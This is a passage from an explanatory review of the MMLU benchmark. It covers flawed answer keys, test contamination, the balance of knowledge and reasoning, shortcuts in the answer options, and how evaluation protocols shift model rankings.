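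Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when its top models are statistically indistinguishable and score near the highest level that seems attainable. They studied 60 benchmarks, including MMLU, and found high or very high saturation in 29. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and larger ones less so. MMLU is old, but it is still large enough to detect gaps of less than a point. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026), which ranks benchmarks, places MMLU 126th and attributes its low position mainly to saturation.

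The standard error accounts only for chance in the choice of questions, so it would be just as small if hundreds of answers in the key were wrong.

### Errors in the questions and answers

Gema, Leang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with MMLU?*, had 14 experts check 5,700 items, 100 chosen at random from each subject. They called the checked set MMLU-Redux. For each item, the experts decided whether the question and the options were clear. They then worked out how many of the options were correct and, if there was exactly one, whether it matched the answer key. Where possible, they also found the item's original source. They sorted the errors into five types:

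- **Unclear question.** One econometrics item tells the reader to "consider again the VAR model of equation 16", but the item contains no such equation.
- **Unclear options.** In some chemistry items, part of the question had become option A, and the original option D was missing.
- **No correct answer.** This can happen when someone shortens a list of five options to four and removes the right one.
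- **Several correct answers.** A formal logic item accepts (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C but rejects F ∧ L ∧ ¬C, which means the same thing.
- **Wrong answer in the key.** According to one virology item, the best way to prevent future Ebola outbreaks is to send in European and American army teams.

More than 9% of the checked items had an error. The sample weights every subject equally, but large subjects count for more in the full test. Adjusting for this, Gema and colleagues estimate that 6.49% of all MMLU items, or about 910, contain errors. Virology was the worst subject, with errors in 57% of the checked items and a wrong answer key in about a third. The error rate was 26% for logical fallacies and more than 20% for college chemistry.

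Some of these judgments are debatable. When three annotators checked the same items in five error-prone subjects, their agreement ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Gema and colleagues also scored ten leading models of 2024 on only the correct items in the five worst subjects, and they report large changes in rank. In virology, Llama 3.1 405B rose from eighth to first among the ten. They report this as a rise from 16th to first, but the 16th place was among all the models on a public leaderboard.

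The new virology ranking is also based on only 43 correct items. Four models tied for first with 40 right answers, and the last-placed model had 37. A three-question difference could easily be due to chance.

Another striking result probably comes from a technical fault. GPT-4 scored 91% on all the human sexuality items but 43% on those without errors. Removing faulty items can't cause such a fall, because GPT-4 got only 9% of all the items wrong, which is too few to make up more than half of those that remain.

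*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that flawed items can change rankings. The team used language models to check 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, against 19 rules that educators follow when writing exam questions. They then removed every item that broke two or more rules and compared ten models on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from third to first, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from second to fourth. The changes were larger than those from removing the same number of items at random. But this ranking combines all 12 benchmarks, and most of the others had more writing errors than MMLU, so the effect on MMLU alone may be smaller.

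### Why 6.49% errors do not mean a maximum of 93.5%

Even if 6.49% of MMLU's items are faulty, a model can score above 93.51%, because a model with perfect knowledge would still get some of the faulty items right. If two options are correct, it may pick the one in the key, and if a question is unclear, the intended answer may still be the most plausible. For example, many of MMLU's law questions don't say which country's law applies, but a model that assumes US law will usually give the intended answer.

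A model that answers every sound item correctly scores 93.51% plus 6.49% times the share of faulty items on which its answer matches the answer key. Its score is 95.1% if that share is a quarter and 96.8% if it is half. A model that had memorized the whole key could score 100%, because it would also give the wrong answers that the key marks as correct.

Gema and colleagues found possible signs of such memorization. In professional law and formal logic, some models matched the answer key about as often on faulty questions as on correct ones, or more often. In law, though, the unstated assumption about the country could also explain this.

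The faulty items make scores near the top hard to interpret. GPT-5.2's score of 92.4% means it missed about 1,070 items. If it lost the point on all of the roughly 910 faulty items, it made about 160 real mistakes. If it matched the answer key on half of them, it made about 610 real mistakes. Two models with the same knowledge could also get different scores because they respond differently to faulty items.

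The maximum also affects estimates of progress. Krakauer fitted an S-shaped curve to the record scores over time, and it levels off at 94%. This is weak evidence for a real limit, since the curve was fitted to seven points and a straight line fits them almost as well. But if the limit were 94%, the gain from 90.0% to 92.4% would represent about 0.94 units of ability, three times as much as with a limit of 100%. Errors in the test could therefore explain part of the slowdown since 2023.

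### Looking for leaked questions

Faulty questions mostly lower scores, while contamination tends to raise them. MMLU's questions came from free websites, and the test itself has been public since 2020, so models may have seen many of the questions and answers during training.

The most direct check is to search the training data. Developers usually look for n-grams, short sequences of words, that also appear in the benchmark. This method misses questions that have been reworded or translated. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a report on two open models, describes training samples that contained questions from a mathematics benchmark, translated into Chinese. The samples shared almost no n-grams with the originals but still revealed the answers. The developers used a language model as a judge to find these samples and removed them before training.

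Outsiders rarely have access to the training data, so they often search the web instead. Balepur and colleagues searched Google for a sample of MMLU items and had GPT-5 decide whether each question appeared in the results with its answer. They found 45% of the items online, often on flashcard and tutoring sites. When people checked the method on items from several benchmarks, 86% of the items it flagged were online, but it also missed many that were.

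Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found only 13.8% of 513 MMLU items online. They used a different search service, Tavily, and counted an item only if the search results contained at least 30% of its eight-word sequences and the exact answer. Tavily was also one of the least accurate services in Balepur and colleagues' comparison, so 45% is probably closer to the truth.

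An item's presence online doesn't prove that a model memorized it. In Balepur and colleagues' study, the ten models averaged 85% on the MMLU items that were online and 75% on the others. If the two groups are equally difficult, leaks gave the models 10 extra points on the 45% of items that were online, which raised their average score by 4.5 points, more than the record has risen since 2023. But well-known facts are more likely to appear on flashcards and are probably easier, so the true effect could be much smaller.

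To test directly for memorization, Reddy M and Karmakar hid one wrong option in each question and asked six models to fill it in. Knowing the subject helps less with this than with answering the question, because there are many possible wrong options. The models reproduced the exact wording 14.2% of the time on average, which suggests some memorization, although a model can sometimes guess the hidden option from the pattern of the other three.

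The paper's headline figure, that 72.5% of items trigger signs of memorization, is much less convincing because it also counts partial matches and cases where a model filled in a missing word in the question. Language models learn to predict words from context, so they can often fill in a missing word in a question they have never seen.

In the same study, researchers reworded 100 questions to see whether unfamiliar wording made them harder. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, but GPT-4o's rose by 8.9 points. DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, scored 29% on the original questions, barely better than guessing. That looks like a fault in how the researchers read its answers, which makes the averages hard to trust.

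Other methods check a model's probabilities for signs of contamination, such as unusual confidence in the exact wording of a question. *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination* (2026) cites evidence that these signs become much less informative for models with very large training sets. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes a newer problem, which is that models with web search can find a benchmark's answers during the test.

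### Inflation with and without changes in rank

Contamination can inflate scores without changing which model is best. Suppose one model would get 90% on unseen questions and another 88%, and both have memorized the same fifth of the test. Their scores rise to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 92% and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.88 = 90.4%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6, but the order stays the same. Both scores would overstate the models' ability relative to human experts, but a buyer comparing the two models would still choose the better one.

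If only the weaker model has memorized those questions, it scores 90.4% against the stronger model's 90%, and the ranking is wrong. This could happen if one developer removed benchmark questions from its training data and another did not. The closer two models are, the less contamination it takes to reverse their order.

When Balepur and colleagues removed the items that were online, their ten models stayed in the same order, even though the top four were within two points of each other. This result again combines all 12 benchmarks, so it doesn't rule out changes in the order on MMLU alone.

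Writing new questions is a more direct test, because no model can have memorized them. *YourBench* (2025) describes a tool that uses language models to write questions from documents. Given a few Wikipedia pages on each of seven MMLU subjects, the tool wrote new four-option questions for less than $2 per subject. Most of the eight models tested, all from 2023 and 2024, had lower average scores on the new questions than on the original MMLU questions, but the paper reports that all eight ranked in the same order on both sets (ρ = 1).

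In the detailed results, Qwen1 72B and Qwen2.5 7B changed places. Qwen1 72B averaged higher on the MMLU items (79.8% to 78.8%), but Qwen2.5 7B averaged higher on the new questions (70.8% to 69.9%). If no other pair changed places, ρ is about 0.98.

The paper also reports a much lower rank correlation, 0.30, across all 56 combinations of model and subject. The correlation is lower largely because some subjects became harder and others easier, which affects all the models. For example, the new social science questions were much harder than MMLU's. In virology, seven of the eight models did better on the new questions, as one would expect if more than half of the old ones were faulty.

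However, Reddy M and Karmakar report that MMLU-CF, a version of MMLU rebuilt to exclude leaked questions, gave lower scores and changed the ranking. The YourBench models were also mostly far apart on MMLU, with averages as low as 50%, so moderate contamination would rarely have changed their order. The two models that did change places were one point apart on MMLU, a smaller gap than the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

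## Does MMLU test knowledge or reasoning?

MMLU mainly tests knowledge. In experiments from 2024, models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did little better on MMLU than models that answered immediately, except on questions that require calculation. But models that know more also tend to reason better, so this emphasis on knowledge affects rankings less than one might expect. The multiple-choice format also affects scores, because picking the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and some models depend on the list more than others.

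### Why researchers built MMLU-Pro

In the first half of 2024, most leading models scored between 86% and 87% on MMLU, about where GPT-4 had been a year earlier. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) suggested three causes in *MMLU-Pro*. With only three wrong options per question, models could find the right answer through shortcuts. Most questions needed knowledge but little reasoning, and faulty questions held scores down. The team built a new test, MMLU-Pro, to address all three.

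The first step in building MMLU-Pro was to run eight small models on MMLU and drop every question that more than four answered correctly. This removed 5,886 questions, or 42% of the total, including 60% of the business questions and 57% of the history questions but only 16% of the mathematics questions. The filter alone raised the combined share of mathematics, natural science, computing and engineering questions from 22% to 27%.

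The team then added harder problems from a science website and two university-level collections, TheoremQA and SciBench. GPT-4-Turbo wrote extra wrong options to bring each question up to ten. Human experts checked the results with another model's help, and among the questions from MMLU they found 1,953 options that were marked wrong but were right. After they deleted these, the average question had 9.47 options. The finished test has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects.

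### What written reasoning adds

A model can answer a question immediately or write out intermediate steps first, a technique called chain of thought. Comparing its scores under the two methods helps to separate knowledge from reasoning. Writing out steps is unlikely to help a model that hasn't learned which organ makes insulin. But it can help a model calculate how long a 600-liter tank takes to fill when a pipe adds 40 liters a minute and a leak loses 15, because after writing "40 − 15 = 25" the model only has to divide 600 by 25.

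Wang and colleagues tried both methods on both tests:

| Model | MMLU, at once | MMLU, with steps | MMLU-Pro, at once | MMLU-Pro, with steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.2% | 88.7% | 53.5% | 72.6% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 86.7% | 86.5% | 48.4% | 63.7% |
| Phi-3 medium | 78.0% | 79.4% | 47.5% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 62.7% | 31.5% | 35.4% |
| Gemma 7B | 66.0% | 62.4% | 27.0% | 33.7% |

Writing out steps raised GPT-4o's score by 19.1 points on MMLU-Pro but only 1.5 on MMLU. The gain was still much larger on MMLU-Pro (0.83 units) than on MMLU (0.14) by the log-odds measure from the previous section, which roughly corrects for the smaller gains near the top of a test. The two weakest models had plenty of room to improve on MMLU, but their scores fell when they wrote out steps.

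In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets, with and without written reasoning steps. As much as 95% of the total gain on MMLU came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's response. On the other questions, answering at once worked about as well. They also collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, in which written steps added an average of 14.2 points on symbol manipulation, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On all other tasks, the average rose only from 56.1% to 56.8%.

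One of the exceptions outside mathematics was MMLU's moral scenarios subject. Each question describes two situations, and the model has to judge both and then choose the option with the right combination of judgments. MMLU lists this subject under the humanities, so its categories are an imperfect guide to which questions need reasoning.

These experiments are the best evidence that MMLU is mostly a knowledge test, but they have limits. A legal question that requires careful inference might look like a knowledge question because a model can do the inference without writing anything down. The models tested also date from before developers widely trained models to reason at length, so newer ones may gain on questions where these did not. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge as well as reasoning. When experts examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes on it, they attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing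 knowledge and 12% to miscalculation.

### Science questions and the rest

Paquin and Jain use a statistical analysis to argue that MMLU's overall score primarily measures how well a model retrieves facts. They compared the STEM subjects with all the others, expecting the STEM subjects to need more reasoning and the rest to rely more on recall. They acknowledge that this division is rough. College biology is a STEM subject that requires a lot of recall, while formal logic is outside STEM but requires inference.

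They found that of the 50 models with the highest overall scores, out of 1,000, 46 were also in the top 50 on the non-STEM questions, but only 39 were in the top 50 on the STEM questions. Someone who used the overall score to choose 50 models for scientific work would therefore include 11 (22%) from outside the STEM top 50. This seems to be because 78% of the test's questions are outside STEM.

However, the paper's own checks weaken this result considerably. The STEM questions are a much shorter test than the full MMLU, and shorter tests give noisier rankings. When Paquin and Jain ranked models on random sets of 3,153 questions, the same number as in STEM, an average of 14.4% of the top 50 were displaced. A random set would displace 22% or more about 9% of the time.

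Random questions are also too easy a comparison, because questions within a subject share a source and a style. Random groups of whole subjects are a fairer comparison, and they displaced 22.4% of the top 50, slightly more than STEM did. The STEM result is therefore no evidence that STEM questions measure a different ability. A buyer who cares about one part of MMLU should still look at the scores for that part, but the same advice would apply to nearly any set of 19 subjects.

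More direct evidence comes from a version of item response theory that gives each model two abilities, one for STEM and one for everything else. Across the models, the two abilities correlated at 0.965. A separate method, which compared equally long halves of the test and corrected for noise, gave 0.977. Both correlations are below 1, and the version with two abilities predicted held-out answers somewhat better, so the abilities seem to differ, but only slightly.

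If both abilities follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.965 means that about 92% of model pairs rank in the same order on both. The difference between the two abilities matters more among similar models because of range restriction. In a group with 30% of the full spread in ability, the correlation would fall to about 0.74, and only about 77% of pairs would rank in the same order.

For 83.5% of the models, the two abilities were within about a quarter of a standard deviation of each other, but Qwen2-72B was 0.88 standard deviations better at STEM, so its overall score understates its value for scientific work. Paquin and Jain report that models with large gaps in this direction tended to be tuned for reasoning.

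### What makes a question difficult

Paquin and Jain also asked whether the same features of a question's wording make it difficult in both the STEM and non-STEM parts of the test. They measured nine features, including the number of logical steps, sentence complexity, word rarity and the density of named entities (such as people, places and organizations). Together, the nine features explained about 7% of the variation in difficulty among STEM questions and less than 4% among the others.

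Under the strictest correction for the grouping of questions by subject, the overall difference in how the nine features affected STEM questions and the rest was not significant at the usual level (*p* = 0.060). An uncorrected test suggested that the features worked very differently, but it was misleading because it treated 14,042 questions from only 57 subjects as independent. Only one feature still differed clearly after the correction. STEM questions with more named entities were harder, while the number of named entities had no effect on the rest. Paquin and Jain suggest that names in a STEM question are extra conditions to keep track of, whereas elsewhere they are cues that help a model to remember. This is plausible, but the data don't establish the cause.

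The length of a question's logical chain is the feature most relevant to whether MMLU tests knowledge or reasoning, and it had almost the same effect in STEM as in other subjects. Each extra unit raised a question's difficulty by 0.060 in STEM and 0.062 elsewhere. If STEM tested reasoning and the other subjects tested recall, we would expect longer chains to matter more in STEM. However, the measure is crude, and on the MATH benchmark it didn't match human difficulty ratings once the researchers accounted for question length.

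Long chains of reasoning also seem to hurt stronger models more, but the difference became small once Paquin and Jain accounted for guessing. The initial correlation between a model's ability and its sensitivity to longer chains was −0.77. Guessing raises weak models' scores on hard questions, which makes them look less sensitive than they are, and simulated data with guessing and no real effect gave a correlation of −0.90. With guessing included in the statistical model, lengthening the chain by one standard deviation lowered the log odds of a correct answer by 0.30 for an average model and by 0.39 for a model one unit stronger.

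The paper therefore supports a narrower claim than its headline. MMLU's average is weighted mostly toward non-STEM subjects, which measure a very slightly different ability from the STEM subjects, and it misrepresents a minority of models. The evidence that MMLU mostly tests recall comes more from the experiments with written reasoning.

### Knowledge tests and reasoning tests

Another approach is to compare MMLU with tests designed to measure reasoning. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 benchmarks that ranked the models reliably. They labeled MMLU a knowledge benchmark, along with others such as MedQA and TruthfulQA. Their reasoning benchmarks included GSM8K, MATH and logic problems from the Law School Admission Test.

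Desai and colleagues found no sign of discriminant validity between the two groups. Excluding summarization, model rankings from benchmarks of different capabilities matched each other as closely as rankings from benchmarks of the same capability. This held both for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

The answers to individual questions gave the same result. The team predicted whether each model would answer a question correctly, using either one ability score for a pair of benchmarks or a separate score for each. They measured the predictions by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had received a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Separate scores raised AUC by only 0.011 when a knowledge test was paired with a reasoning test, and by 0.016 when both were reasoning tests. The reasoning tests therefore differed slightly more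 from each other than from the knowledge tests.

Desai and colleagues also report that the way a benchmark is scored predicts which other benchmarks it agrees with better than its subject does. This finding has little to do with MMLU's multiple-choice format, because the big difference was between benchmarks that use another language model as the judge and all the rest. Multiple-choice tests and tests with short written answers did not form clearly separate groups. The analysis covered benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (whether a model declines harmful requests), but none of knowledge. The effect of the judge is also hard to separate from the effect of the subject, because all the benchmarks with such a judge were refusal tests, and only one refusal test did not use one.

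### How both findings can hold

Paquin and Jain conclude that MMLU mixes two abilities, while Desai and colleagues could not separate knowledge from reasoning. The two results are compatible because the studies differed greatly in how small a difference they could detect. With 14 million answers, Paquin and Jain could distinguish a correlation of 0.965 from 1. A difference that small would be almost undetectable in a study of 53 models.

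To see why, suppose that every benchmark is slightly noisy and would correlate at 0.90 with a second version of itself. Two benchmarks of the same ability would then also correlate at 0.90. If they measured different abilities that correlate at 0.965, the benchmarks would correlate at 0.965 × 0.90 ≈ 0.87. The difference of 0.03 is about as large as the standard error of a single correlation of this size among 53 models. The wide range of model sizes, from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, would also have raised the correlations between benchmarks.

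The studies also divided the questions differently. Paquin and Jain compared two groups of MMLU subjects, and both groups mix recall and reasoning. If the questions were sorted by the ability each one requires, the two abilities might be less closely related than 0.965 indicates.

Desai and colleagues used separate reasoning benchmarks, but gave the models little chance to reason on most of them. They told the models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter and cut off replies after five tokens (words or pieces of words). The instructions for MATH also asked for only the final answer, though those for GSM8K allowed a few short sentences of working. Under similar conditions, GPT-4o scored 53.5% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 72.6% when it could write out its reasoning. Some models gain much more from written steps than others, so a study that let every model reason at length might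 separate knowledge from reasoning more clearly.

### Finding the answer without the question

The options in a multiple-choice question give away some information about the answer, whatever the question is about. The correct option may be longer or more carefully worded than the others, or the wrong ones may resemble each other. To measure how much the options give away, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the correct answer from the options alone. They trained it on some of a benchmark's items and tested it on others.

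The model scored 39% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Someone who knew 19% of the answers and guessed the rest would get the same score. On MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives about 10%, it scored 41%, equivalent to knowing 34% of the answers. Adding options made lucky guesses rarer but left more clues, probably because the extra options, which GPT-4-Turbo wrote, differ in style from the originals. On the MMLU-style questions that YourBench's language models wrote from scratch, the figure was 61%.

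These results show that shortcuts exist, but ordinary models may not use them. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given just the answer options. A model that is also given the question has less need for such clues.

Extra options can also make a test harder by penalizing models for correct answers. *Turkish MMLU Pro* (2026) expanded Turkish exam questions from five options to ten by borrowing options from elsewhere. On the 981 questions that appear in both versions, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 93.7% to 83.1%. It missed 115 questions that it had previously answered correctly, and chose a borrowed option on 102 of them. Some borrowed options may be tempting but wrong, while others may be correct, like the 1,953 that experts found while building MMLU-Pro. The order of the options also changed, which could account for some of the fall.

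### When models have to write the answer

Answer options make a question easier even for a model that works through the problem. Suppose the question is 47 × 83 and the options are 3,896, 3,901, 3,904 and 3,908. Since 7 × 3 = 21, the answer must end in 1, and only one option does. Without the options, the model would have to do the whole multiplication.

Until recently, written answers were hard to grade automatically, because people can express the same answer in many ways. Chandak and colleagues show that a language model can now grade them well if it has the correct answer to compare with. They call this method answer matching. On questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, the best of these graders agreed with human graders about as well as the humans agreed with each other.

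Multiple choice was a much worse guide than answer matching to whether a model could write the correct answer. Chandak and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B's multiple-choice results on the hardest MATH problems with whether it could write the correct answers to the same problems. Agreement was 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.97 for answer matching. In 85% of the cases where the multiple-choice and written results disagreed, the model picked the right option but couldn't write the right answer.

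Scores can fall sharply when models aren't shown the answer options. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) gave 12 models 2,576 medical exam questions, many from the US licensing exam that also supplied practice questions for MMLU. The average score was 82.3% with options and 50.9% without. Lucky guesses explain little of this drop. A model that knows 76.4% of the answers and guesses the rest among four options would score 82.3%, so it would lose only about 6 points without those guesses.

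Part of the remaining fall occurs because many exam questions are too vague without their options, or have several good answers of which only one is on the list. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions from MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, which eliminated more than half of the total and left a set that leaned toward STEM. Nananukul and Kejriwal kept all their questions, so some of the answers they counted as wrong may have been reasonable. The 31-point fall is therefore an upper estimate of how much the models relied on the options.

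In the same study, the two strongest models also reconstructed about a quarter of the hidden questions from the options alone. They may have remembered the questions from training or guessed them from a distinctive list of diseases or drugs. Models scored 7.4 points higher on the questions they could reconstruct, and 14.5 points higher when they had to write the answer. But most of their correct answers were to questions they could not reconstruct, so memory of the exam can't explain most of the score.

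Removing the answer options lowers scores, but it doesn't always change the order of the models. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) tested six chatbots on news questions with and without options. Accuracy fell from 86.9% to about 71% without options, but the chatbots ranked in the same order. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) found much less agreement between the two formats' rankings. Kendall's τ was 0.67 on one dataset and 0.09 on another, so the formats agreed on the order of 84% of model pairs on the first dataset and 55% on the second.

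Chandak and colleagues found that several of 17 models changed rank on MMLU-Pro, the closest of these tests to MMLU, when they had to write their answers instead of choosing from options. R1-Distill Llama 70B and Gemma 3 27B fell considerably, while some of OpenAI's models rose. The researchers think this may be because companies tune chat models to write answers, whereas the makers of some open-weight models pay more attention to multiple-choice benchmarks. However, many of the smaller changes were not statistically significant, and the comparison covers only questions that make sense without options.

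Even when the ranking stays the same, multiple choice can understate the gap between models. Nananukul and Kejriwal paired a smaller and a larger model from each of six developers. The larger model led by an average of 10.1 points with answer options and 13.4 points without them, and the gap grew in all six pairs.

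## Does the ranking depend on how the test is run?

How testers run MMLU can change which model ranks higher, mainly when the models' scores are close. Rewording the instructions moves most scores by a point or two and leaves the order nearly intact. Letting each model reason through a question many times and counting its most common answer can change the order more, because some models gain much more from this than others. Scores from different testers are the hardest to compare, since they may have used quite different methods.

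### What testers can change

An evaluation protocol is the way a tester runs a benchmark. On MMLU, the prompt can include five solved examples from the same subject ("five-shot") or none ("zero-shot"). The tester can reword the instructions, reorder the answer options or label them with symbols other than A to D. The model can answer immediately or write out its reasoning first. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so their answers can vary between attempts. The tester can therefore ask each question many times and count the most common answer as the model's choice.

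The tester also has to turn the model's output into an answer, either by comparing the probabilities of the four letters, as Hendrycks and colleagues did, or by letting the model write a response and searching it for the model's choice. Both methods can fail. For example, if a model is about to write "The correct answer is D", its first word will almost certainly be "The", so the probabilities of A, B, C and D as the first word are all tiny and reveal little about its choice.

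In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that Qwen3-14B scored between 75.2% and 77.2% on 1,000 MMLU questions under three workable protocols. It scored 21.1%, worse than guessing, when Verma used a chat-style prompt and read the answer from the first-word probabilities. A similar mismatch between prompt and scoring method changed Llama-3.1-8B's score by 12.6 points but Mistral-7B's by only 1.6, so no standard correction would fix such scores.

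When a test searches a model's text for the answer, the score can depend on the search rule and the limit on answer length. Verma applied three search rules to the same Qwen3-8B answers to GSM8K, the arithmetic test, and got scores of 90.4%, 87.9% and 54.6%. The rule with the lowest score sometimes picked up a number from the middle of the working. In another test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens per answer and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024, because the shorter limit stopped it before it reached an answer.

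### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

In December 2023, Google announced that its new model, Gemini Ultra, was the first to beat the estimated expert score of 89.8% on MMLU. The technical report, *Gemini* (2023), lists 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and 87.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4. The same table also lists scores from the usual five-shot protocol, where GPT-4 was ahead, and an appendix has two more comparisons:

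| Protocol | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | 83.7% | 86.4% (OpenAI's figure) | GPT-4 by 2.7 |
| Most probable answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% | GPT-4 by 0.2 |
| Vote over 32 attempts with reasoning | 85.0% | about 87.3% | GPT-4 by about 2.3 |
| Vote over 32 attempts, with a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% | Gemini Ultra by 2.7 |

Gemini Ultra led under only one of the four protocols, uncertainty-routed chain of thought, which Google devised for the report. The model reasons through each question 32 times. If enough attempts agree, their answer counts; otherwise, the model's immediate answer does. With a threshold of 60%, for example, 24 votes for B would make B the final answer, but with a split of 12, 11 and 9, the immediate answer would count. Google set the threshold separately for each model, using MMLU's validation questions.

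The fallback helped Gemini Ultra so much because voting made its answers worse on questions where the vote was unclear. Voting with the fallback differs from plain voting only on those questions, and it scored 5 points higher, so plain voting lost 5 points there. Voting with the fallback differs from immediate answers only on questions where the vote was clear, and it scored 6 points higher, so voting gained 6 points there. Plain voting includes both the gain and the loss, so it beat immediate answers by just 1 point. GPT-4 scored about the same with and without the fallback, so it did not have the weakness that Google's method corrected in Gemini Ultra.

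Comparing 90.0% with 87.3% is fair in that both models were tested the same way. Mai and Liang criticize a Google blog post that instead compared Gemini Ultra's 90.0% with GPT-4's five-shot score of 86.4%. But the method behind the 90.0% and 87.3% scores is an unusual way to use a model. Someone who asks a question once and wants a quick answer gets performance closer to that in the first two rows, where Gemini Ultra was level with GPT-4 or behind it.

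### Why HELM ran the test again

Mai and Liang work on HELM, a Stanford University project that tests language models with open-source software. In 2024 they re-ran MMLU because developers' scores were hard to compare. Developers used different prompting methods, often left out details of their prompts and sometimes tested private versions of their models. Outsiders couldn't always reproduce the results. For example, Google reported a five-shot score of 71.8% for Gemini Pro, but other researchers measured 65.2%.

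For the new test, Mai and Liang gave models the same five examples in each subject, used all the test questions and read each answer from the text the model generated. They couldn't use the probabilities a model assigned to each answer because some companies' models don't provide them. They compared their results with the developers' own scores for 25 models. Claude 2.1 had the largest drop, from the developer's 78.5% to 73.5%, and Gemma 7B had the largest rise, from 64.3% to 66.1%.

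All eight closed models, whose parameters are not public, scored lower on HELM than their developers had reported, by 3.1 points on average, while the 17 open-weight models scored 0.5 points higher on average. Only 15 of the 300 pairs of models changed order, but in 12 of those pairs an open-weight model overtook a closed one. Claude 2.1 fell from 6th to 11th. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 stayed first and second, though the gap between them grew from 0.4 points to 2.2.

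A developer's figure may be correct even if the model scores lower on HELM. The Gemini report also lists 78.5% for Claude 2, but labels it as a score with written reasoning, which HELM didn't allow. This difference could explain much of Claude 2.1's drop. HELM also couldn't treat every model identically. Anthropic's software rejected the standard prompt for Claude 2, and Claude 3 replied in full sentences, a style that would have lost it points if Mai and Liang hadn't added an instruction to answer with a single letter.

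Comparing scores from different testers can produce misleading rankings. For GPT-4 without written reasoning, OpenAI reported a score of 86.4%, Google reported 84.2% and HELM reported 82.4%, though they may have tested different versions of the model. Gemini Ultra's five-shot score of 83.7% is below the first two figures and above the third.

### Moves of eight places

Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, made more than 20 small changes to how they ran MMLU and measured the effect on the ranking. They tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama 2, Yi, Mistral and Phi families, with about 3 billion to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the effect of seven changes, calculated from the accuracies in the paper. The 11 models form 55 pairs.

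| Change to the zero-shot test | Pairs that changed order | Largest move |
|---|---|---|
| "Correct Answer:" instead of "Answer:" | 2 | 1 place |
| Five examples instead of none | 2 | 2 places |
| Options in a new order, each keeping its letter | 3 | 2 places |
| Rare symbols instead of A to D | 10 | 4 places |
| Each option scored separately by the probability of its text | 13 | 5 places |
| Right answer always B | 13 | 8 places |
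| Right answer always A | 15 | 10 places |

The paper's headline claim is that models can move by up to eight places, as Llama-2-7B-chat did when it rose from 10th to 2nd with the right answer always B. The paper's results include an even larger move, since Llama-2-7B rose from last to first when the right answer was always A. Both models tended to favor a particular letter, and a model that always chose B would score 100% on a test where B is always right. These results demonstrate a real bias, but they are little evidence about ordinary rankings, because MMLU's right answers fall on all four letters.

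The changes in the middle of the table are more worrying, especially the change in scoring method. Testers sometimes use cloze scoring, which involves showing a model one option at a time and comparing the probabilities it assigns to them. This was the default for ARC, a test of school science. Under cloze scoring, Yi-6B fell from 3rd to 8th on MMLU, while the similarly sized Mistral-7B moved by only one place. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that training may have fitted Yi-6B too closely to the standard format, but they couldn't check this without its training data. Cloze scoring also narrowed the range of the 11 models' scores from 32 points to 9, so smaller differences were enough to change the order.

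Yi-6B fell from 3rd to 9th when the options were shuffled so that the right answer moved to a different letter. But this experiment covered only three subjects, with about 300 questions in total, so a score of 40% has a standard error of 2.8 points. Most of the models scored within a few points of their neighbors in the ranking, so chance could explain many of the changes in rank.

### Newer models move less

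More recent results suggest that stronger models are less sensitive to such details. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) gave 1,000 MMLU questions to 31 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and repeated the test with reworded instructions. No model moved by more than three places, and the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of about 0.99. GPT-5 replaced Gemini 3 Flash in first place, but the two models were only two questions apart each time.

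With the new wording, the scores of 29 of the models changed by less than 2 points. The two exceptions were older Llama models. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 68.9% to 79.4%, and Llama 3.1 70B fell from 75.4% to 68.8%. The 405B model reached 84.8% when the prompt also included a question about how confident it was, so its low scores probably came more from answers in the wrong format than from a lack of knowledge.

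The researchers also shuffled the options on ARC, which gave a ranking that correlated at 0.96 with the original, and replaced the letters with numbers, which gave 0.98. The corresponding figure for the rare symbols in Alzahrani and colleagues' study is 0.78. Numbers are more familiar labels than rare symbols, so the comparison isn't exact, but it fits other evidence. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) reports that larger models are less sensitive to the prompt on MMLU than smaller ones in the same series, and that chat models are less sensitive than base models. Adding one worked example also reduced sensitivity considerably.

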